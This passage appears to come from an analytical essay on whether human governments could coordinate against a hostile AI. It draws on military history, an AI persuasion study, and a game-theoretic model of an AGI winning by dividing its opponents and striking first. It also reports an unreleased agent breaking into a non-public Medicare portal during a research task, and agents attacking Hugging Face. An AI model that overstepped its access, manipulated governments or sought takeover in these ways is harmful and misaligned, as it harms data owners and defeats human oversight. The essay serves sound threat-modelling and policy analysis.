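A more important objection for a human coalition is that Cortés did not split one, since Tlaxcala and the Aztecs were already enemies when he arrived. Neither had promised to defend Mexico against Europeans. Many historians now see the war as one between local states in which the Spaniards were at first a useful addition. Tlaxcala fared comparatively well, keeping its own council and various privileges under Spanish rule, although later epidemics killed most of its people. Its leaders probably thought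 they were using Cortés to destroy a hated empire. The nearest equivalent today may be a country that fears the United States or China more than an AI, and accepts the AI's help against that rival.

The conquerors weren't especially united either. Cortés had to defeat Narváez before he could finish the war, and Pizarro's followers fought each other while they were still conquering Peru. Kokotajlo suggested that the conquerors were united "in the ways that mattered" and that AIs might also win while competing with each other. If so, a unified AI's main advantage would be its opponents' rivalries, and it might win even if its copies sometimes got in each other's way.

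### Could an AI talk a government out of the war?

Cortés needed interpreters and months of marching to find his allies. An AI could speak to every government at once, each in its own language, and there is now good evidence that AI models can be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

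In three of the experiments, people in Britain rated how much they agreed with a policy, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders competed for cash prizes, and the debaters helped choose the topics.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (percentage points) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
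| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. Their coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but the coaching did not significantly improve their results. The AI lost its advantage when it had to write messages as short as the debaters' and just as slowly. Normally it wrote about 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. It could therefore make many more factual claims, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

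In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Conversations with an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

The effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

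A government deciding whether to desert its partners is in a very different position from someone with a pound to give away. Its members would know that the offer came from the enemy. They would have advisers, intelligence reports, weeks to argue about it, partners urging them to stay, and far more to lose from being wrong. The AI's advantage came from fitting more claims into a short conversation, which should matter less to a cabinet that can have specialists check a long document. But the AI still had a lead of 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

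The results apply more directly to the people around a government. An AI could hold millions of conversations with voters about whether the war was worth its cost, or many with junior officials who did not know they were talking to it. But as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, an AI still has to reach people and hold their attention, and their participants were volunteers in a paid study. Any fading of the persuasive effect would limit such a campaign unless the AI kept it up, but would matter less if the AI needed only one decision, such as a vote in parliament on an armistice. Human governments could also answer the AI's claims and reassure each other using AI models they trusted.

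### When models treat humanity as one player

Formal models of a conflict between humans and AI often leave out a separate peace because they treat humanity as a single player. In a model by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, humanity and one AGI each decide once, at the same time, whether to attack the other or leave it alone. The model's payoffs are illustrative.

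| | AGI attacks | AGI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AGI 0 |
| Humans leave AGI alone | Humans 0, AGI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they could have had. The model clearly explains why distrust could lead to war, and treating humans as a single player is a reasonable simplification for that purpose.

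A model that treats humanity as a single player can't represent an offer to only some of the humans. Suppose humanity consists of two governments, and each gets 500 if both fight. The AGI offers one of them 700 to stay out, then beats the other, which is left with 100. Humans now have 800 in total instead of 1,000, so a single player would refuse. But the first government gains 200, so it may well accept if it believes the offer.

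Division can also start a war that a united humanity would have avoided. The payoffs change if the AGI depends on people to run its power stations. It then gets 4,000 from peace and only 3,000 from attacking humans who have left it alone. If it expects humans to attack with probability p, staying peaceful is worth 4,000(1 − p) to it, and attacking is worth 1,000p + 3,000(1 − p). It should attack only if p is above 50%.

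A single human government with a 20% chance of attacking would be safe from a first strike by the AGI. If four governments each had an independent 20% chance, and any one of them could start the war, the chance of an attack would be 59%, and the AGI would do better to strike first. To prevent that strike, every government able to attack the AGI would have to make a believable promise not to, including governments that could not believe the same promise from each other.

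## Would divided command cost more against a faster opponent?

Even when all partners stay in the war and do their share of the fighting, they still have to agree on what to do, and the coalition loses strength while they argue. States have long accepted this. Bensahel (2007), in *International Alliances and Military Effectiveness*, points out that great powers have often fought beside partners since the Greek city-states, and that the United States has fought almost all its wars that way. Many of those wars lasted months or years, so partners who decided badly, or failed to decide, often had time to try again.

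### How partners get in each other's way

When every government has to agree, a coalition can't act until the slowest one answers. Suppose each government takes 12 hours on average to answer a proposal, and the answers arrive independently and at random. The average wait for all n answers is then 12 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) hours.

| Governments | Average wait for all to answer | Average wait for a majority to answer |
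|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 2 | 18 hours | 18 hours |
| 10 | 35 hours | 10 hours |
| 40 | 51 hours | 9 hours |

Even if each government decides as quickly in a coalition of forty as it would alone, getting everyone's agreement takes longer in a larger coalition because it is more likely to include a government that is slow that day. Majority voting would remove this delay, but governments rarely let others outvote them on how to use their own troops. During NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, several governments reviewed proposed targets, which delayed some strikes and ruled out others.

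Partners with different aims may also settle on a plan that neither would have chosen alone. In 1916 Britain and France attacked on the Somme largely because their armies met there, although the German defences were strong and the British commander preferred Flanders.

Even after partners agree on a plan, governments limit what their soldiers may do. In Afghanistan, Germany kept most of its troops in the quieter north, so an allied commander who needed them in the south couldn't simply send for them. In coalition air campaigns, an officer from each country may hold a "red card", the power to refuse a mission for that country's aircraft.

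Governments also hide information from their partners. Britain read many German ciphers in the Second World War but never officially told the Soviet Union. When it warned Moscow about German plans before the battle of Kursk in 1943, it disguised the source, which made the warning harder to judge.

Differences in language and equipment can hurt a coalition even when its members hide nothing from each other. In February 1942 a Dutch admiral, Karel Doorman, led Dutch, British, American and Australian ships against a Japanese invasion force near Java. The ships had hardly trained together and had no common signal code, so an American liaison officer on Doorman's flagship had to translate his orders for the others. The coalition lost five warships in the battle and the Japanese lost none, though the Japanese also had better torpedoes and had aircraft spotting for them. A British general, Archibald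 Wavell, had taken unified command of the region's forces in January but gave it up two days before the battle. His command lasted less than six weeks, which was too short to teach four navies one set of signals.

### Who gives the orders

Morey found that coalitions with a unified command won most often, but unified commanders vary a great deal in what they can do. Governments almost never hand over their armies outright. Under NATO's rules, each member keeps "full command" of its forces, including the right to take them home, and lends the alliance's commander a narrower authority to give them tasks. The commander's staff also matters, because a general who has to rely on his own country's officers knows much less about what the other armies can do. In Dwight Eisenhower's headquarters in 1944, British and American officers worked in the same departments, and his deputy was British.

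Cappella Zielinski and Grauer (2020) argue in *Organizing for performance* that no single command structure suits every coalition, because the right one depends on what each partner contributes. They say the structure has to make efficient use of those contributions, which may be very unequal, while discouraging partners from shirking. Their evidence comes from British and French operations in the First World War and Axis operations in the Second.

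Stalingrad shows how a strong leading partner can misuse a weaker one by giving it orders without listening to it. In the autumn of 1942, a Romanian army under German direction held a long stretch of the front north-west of the city. It had too few heavy anti-tank guns, and when its commander asked for help against the Soviet forces gathering opposite him, the Germans gave him little. In November, Soviet tanks broke through his lines and helped to surround the German army in the city.

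On this view, a coalition against an AI would be awkward to organise. The United States and China are too evenly matched for either to easily accept orders from the other, and a company that owns data centres would contribute something very different from an infantry division. The partners might also have to improvise. Cappella Zielinski and Grauer count at least one coalition in 36 of the 49 major battles fought in interstate wars since 1990, and most of these coalitions were ad hoc.

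Kelly Grieco's *War by coalition*, a 2016 doctoral thesis, puts more weight on the institutions that partners build. Grieco argues that the most effective coalitions plan together politically and militarily, have one commander with a mixed staff, and share information freely. These arrangements help partners manage their fears about each other and so work more closely. Grieco tested the theory on coalition wars between 1816 and 2007 and on two detailed cases, Britain and France in 1914–18 and again in May and June 1940. The main finding is that differences in these institutions account for differences in battlefield performance, both between coalitions and within one coalition over time.

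Comparing the same two countries twice controls for many things, including their languages and most of their habits, but not for how much they trusted each other.

### The Allied command in March 1918

British and French armies fought side by side in France from August 1914, but for most of the war each took orders only from its own commander. By early 1918 these were Douglas Haig and Philippe Pétain. The Allies had created a Supreme War Council in November 1917, after Germany and Austria-Hungary routed the Italians at Caporetto. The council tried to form a common reserve of divisions under a committee led by the French general Ferdinand Foch. Haig refused to contribute any divisions, and he and Pétain relied on a private promise to help each other.

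Germany attacked the British on 21 March, close to where the British and French armies met. Pétain sent French divisions to help within days, but as the British fell back, Haig had to protect the Channel ports to the north-west while Pétain had to protect Paris to the south-west. On 24 March Pétain ordered his commanders above all to keep the French armies together, and to stay in contact with the British only if they could. If the two armies had retreated in those different directions, the Germans could have driven between them and taken Amiens, whose railways supplied much of the British front.

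Political leaders and generals from both countries met at Doullens on 26 March. The first draft of their agreement gave Foch authority only around Amiens. The final text asked him to coordinate the Allied armies on the whole Western Front, but he could still only persuade their commanders. On 3 April, at Beauvais, the governments gave him strategic direction of operations, and this time American representatives agreed too. Each national commander kept control of tactics and could appeal to his own government if he thought an order from Foch endangered his army.

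Foch insisted that the armies hold their ground and stay in contact, and French troops took over more of the line in front of Amiens. The Germans stopped about 16 kilometres short of the city and called off the offensive on 5 April. Foch's contribution is hard to judge, because French divisions were already on their way before Doullens and the German infantry had outrun its supplies on ground that the fighting of 1916 had wrecked.

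The new command could not prevent another surprise. On 27 May the Germans attacked the French on the river Aisne and reached the Marne within days, while many of Foch's reserves were farther north. But Foch could now move troops between the armies much more easily. In July he had four British divisions sent to help the French. The British government reminded Haig that he could appeal, but he chose not to. For the attack near Amiens that August, Foch placed a French army under Haig's orders.

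### Did danger produce the unity?

The timing of the two main steps suggests that military crises pushed the Allies to unify their command. They set up their council after the defeat at Caporetto and gave Foch his authority five days after the German attack began. In early March 1918, Haig refused to give even a few divisions to a common reserve, but by the end of the month he supported a French commander for the whole front.

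But Britain and France had been in great danger before. In early September 1914 German troops were within about 40 kilometres of Paris, and the British commander wanted to pull his army out of the line to recover. The British government sent its war secretary, Lord Kitchener, to France to make him stay. The allies then won the battle of the Marne and kept their separate commands. In 1917 the British government placed Haig under a French general, Robert Nivelle, but only for one offensive. The offensive failed badly, which made the idea of a French commander less attractive.

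In March 1918, unlike earlier in the war, the alternative to a common command had visibly failed. Haig and Pétain had promised to help each other, and within four days it was clear that the promise would not hold if it meant leaving Paris exposed. Danger probably made a common command acceptable, but the leaders had also needed years of bad experience to see why weaker arrangements were not enough. Britain was at war for 1,560 days, and Foch's coordinating role covered only the last 230, about 15%.

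The last step alone took five days, from the German attack to the meeting at Doullens. The Allies withstood that delay, a third of the 15-day offensive, because the Germans advanced mostly on foot. In May 1940 German tanks crossed the river Meuse on the 13th and reached the sea on the 20th, so a five-day delay would have lasted more than two-thirds of their advance.

When Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940, the British army in France was already under French command, although its general, Lord Gort, could appeal to London. Belgium had stayed neutral and refused to plan with France and Britain until it was invaded. On 21 May the new French commander-in-chief, Maxime Weygand, went to Ypres to arrange a joint counterattack but left before Gort arrived. The general coordinating the northern armies was fatally injured in a car crash on his way back. On 25 May Gort took two divisions he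 had promised for the counterattack and used them to close a gap near the Belgians. Most of his army escaped through Dunkirk.

France signed an armistice on 22 June, six weeks after the invasion began. Poor coordination was only part of the reason. The French high command had sent its best reserves towards the Netherlands while the main German attack came through the Ardennes, and a single state could have made the same mistake. Still, when the situation changed faster than commanders could meet, a formal chain of command was not enough.

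### Two days in a long war and a short one

Even an alliance designed for speed can be slow. The United States and Canada set up NORAD, a joint air defence command, in the late 1950s because Soviet bombers could reach them within hours. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Canada's prime minister, John Diefenbaker, took about two days to approve an American request to raise the alert level of Canadian forces. His defence minister quietly got most of them ready without permission.

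A two-day delay takes up about 3% of a 60-day campaign but two-thirds of a three-day attack, so it can be a nuisance in the first and decisive in the second. Even in the 60-day campaign, five decisions that each take two days would use up a sixth of the time if the partners made them one after another and did nothing useful while they waited.

The length of the campaign is only a rough guide to the harm done by slow decisions, which depends on whether an order still fits the situation when it goes out. Suppose a single state takes 12 hours to decide on an order and a coalition takes 48. Suppose also that the situation changes at random, at a constant average rate, and that an order no longer fits after any change. If there is an even chance of a change within h hours, an order that takes d hours to decide still fits with probability 2^(−d/h).

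| Time in which the situation has an even chance of changing | Single state's order still fits | Coalition's order still fits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 98% | 93% | 5 points |
| 2 days | 84% | 50% | 34 points |
| 18 hours | 63% | 16% | 47 points |
| 6 hours | 25% | Under 1% | 25 points |
| 1 hour | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

A faster opponent increases the disadvantage of divided command, up to a point. With these delays, the disadvantage is greatest when the situation has an even chance of changing within 18 hours. Against a much faster opponent, it nearly disappears because the single state is almost always too late as well.

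At that speed, people need orders they can carry out without asking anyone. For instance, an operator might have standing permission to disconnect a data centre for a day, and governments could review the decision afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* similarly advises the boards of individual organisations to name an executive accountable for the risks from AI, and to accept in advance that services may go down briefly so that staff can repair flaws faster.

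NORAD shows that two countries can share a command for a narrow task. On the morning of 11 September 2001, a Canadian general was in charge of its operations centre in Colorado and helped direct the response to the attacks on the United States.

A single state can write its own standing orders, but coalition members would have to agree on whose data centres an officer may cut off, on what evidence, and who pays if the alarm is false. Some governments would refuse, since a mistaken shutdown could stop hospitals or look to a rival like an attack. Standing orders would therefore move the argument from during the war to before it, when governments have more time to negotiate but less reason to compromise.

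### How fast could an AI act?

The best evidence of speed comes from computer break-ins. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports advice from Australia's Department of Home Affairs that frontier AI is shortening attack timelines from days to hours. The department's *Policy Advisory* warns that, with these models, weaknesses that agencies already know about have consequences sooner. Cyber Daily describes advice from allied security agencies that delays in repairing flaws are increasingly risky because attackers are starting to use flaws sooner after they are disclosed.

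In November 2026, Tony Burke, the Australian home affairs minister, said that the time between someone detecting a flaw and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. He gave no source in the reported remarks. The figure also describes how soon an attack begins, not how soon it achieves anything that matters in a war. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, needed days to organise themselves and break in.

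Much else would still happen at the speed of ships, factories and construction crews. A cargo ship takes two to three weeks to cross the Pacific, an advanced chip takes about three months to manufacture, and a large electrical transformer can take more than two years to arrive after a utility orders it. An AI that seized a network overnight would still need power stations, spare parts and robots or people to maintain what it held. Its copies would also lose some time coordinating with each other. Existing weapons are an exception, since a long-range missile can cross an ocean in about half an hour.

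Divided command would therefore do the most harm in decisions about networks and existing weapons, which may have to be made within hours. It would do much less harm in decisions about building chip factories or training soldiers, unless the AI had made those efforts pointless in its first few hours. An AI could also move slowly and stay hidden, and governments would then lose time mainly because they didn't know anything was wrong.

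### How a warning took three months to reach Australia's leaders

In June 2026 OpenAI tested an unreleased agent by asking it to research public spending on medicine in Australia. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research agency. At around four or five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, to trace what happened next.

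| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it, made by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the first time staff looked at it | 35½ hours |
| From then until the agency took the portal offline on 15 September | 4 days |
| From then until the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September | 4 days |

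The Australian government received nothing for about the first nine-tenths of these 92 days. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. He said the company had learned that it is better "to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

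Establishing the facts took work, as OpenAI was searching through billions of agent runs. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. But it sent its warning to the Australian government through a mailbox for public tip-offs. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called this unacceptable and said the company had taken "way too long", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

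The last nine days were lost inside one government, so they would not count towards a coalition penalty. For the first of those days, staff did not know the email existed. They then checked the flaw, confirmed it was real and rated the incident as low impact. When a minister's adviser asked on 19 September whether anyone had told the AI Safety Institute, the agency's head of cybersecurity said no and offered to "circle back with them next week". If attackers need only about 10 hours to use a new flaw, they had more than a dozen times that long between the email's arrival and the portal's closure.

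This was a minor breach in peacetime, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Officials would surely move faster in a war, but some of the reasons for the delay would also exist between governments fighting together. A partner whose own system has caused harm may want to be sure of the facts before admitting anything, and may not know whom to tell. Both sides may also want to control what becomes public. The agency's cybersecurity chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement.

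An Australian parliamentary committee has since tried to shorten the chain. It wrote to Albanese on 12 October that the breach showed the need for robust safeguards, and recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents (Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026). The 46 recommendations in its final report include clear deadlines for reporting incidents and evaluators with "employee-like access" to a company's systems (law firm Piper Alderman's summary, *Australia’s AI Inquiry*, 2026). Where companies must tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, the committee also wants to stop regulators from using that information to penalise them, although regulators could still investigate on their own.

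None of this is law yet. At the time of the breach, companies could decide whether to notify anyone, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate government review and promised legislation for 2027. The review recommends only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which is weaker than the headlines suggest, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), and the government has not released the findings behind it. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in regulation.

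Coalition partners could give each other the kind of protection that companies get when they report incidents. China, for example, could promise in advance that if the United States warned it that an American model had got into Chinese systems, it would not treat the warning itself as grounds for punishment. A short deadline for giving warnings would also help, but it would produce more false alarms, and governments that receive a hundred doubtful warnings a day may stop reading them.

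### Could AI tools speed up the human side?

Human governments would have their own AI systems, which could do much of the staff work that slows a coalition. They could translate orders as an officer speaks, convert one army's map references into another's, combine reports from different countries' sensors, and draft several plans for governments to choose from. Doorman's captains would have had far less trouble understanding him with such help. If it cut the average government's reply time from 12 hours to three, all forty governments in the earlier example would answer within about 13 hours instead of 51.

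The tools would do less about delays that come from disagreement. Germany kept its soldiers in northern Afghanistan for political reasons, and Britain hid its codebreaking because it feared a leak. Better translation would have changed neither decision. AI might help somewhat with secrecy, though. Two governments could let a system they both trust read their intelligence and issue only warnings. It could warn of an imminent attack on a particular power station, for example, without revealing the source. The governments would first have to agree on who builds the system and who may inspect it.

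All this depends on tools that the opponent has not compromised. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) says that AI can greatly improve cybersecurity, but that poorly designed or governed systems open new paths for attackers. Such systems may have more access than they need, rely on unchecked inputs, or act automatically without safeguards. A tool for coalition command would be exposed to all these risks, since it would read reports from many countries and people would want it to act quickly. The tool might even be a copy of the model the coalition was fighting.

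When partners share intelligence, a break-in at any one of them can expose what all of them know. Suppose the opponent has an independent 5% chance of getting into each of ten partners' systems. If the partners keep their intelligence separate, each secret has a 5% chance of being exposed. If they pool all of it and every partner's system can read the pool, the chance that the opponent sees everything is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Partners could reduce this risk by limiting what each of them can read, but they would lose some of the benefit of combining what they know.

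They could also compare answers from different developers' models, keep the tools from giving orders directly, and have officers check each plan. If the checks took six hours, the forty governments would need about 19 hours in all, well under half the original 51. That estimate assumes the officers can recognise a bad plan without using the same tools.
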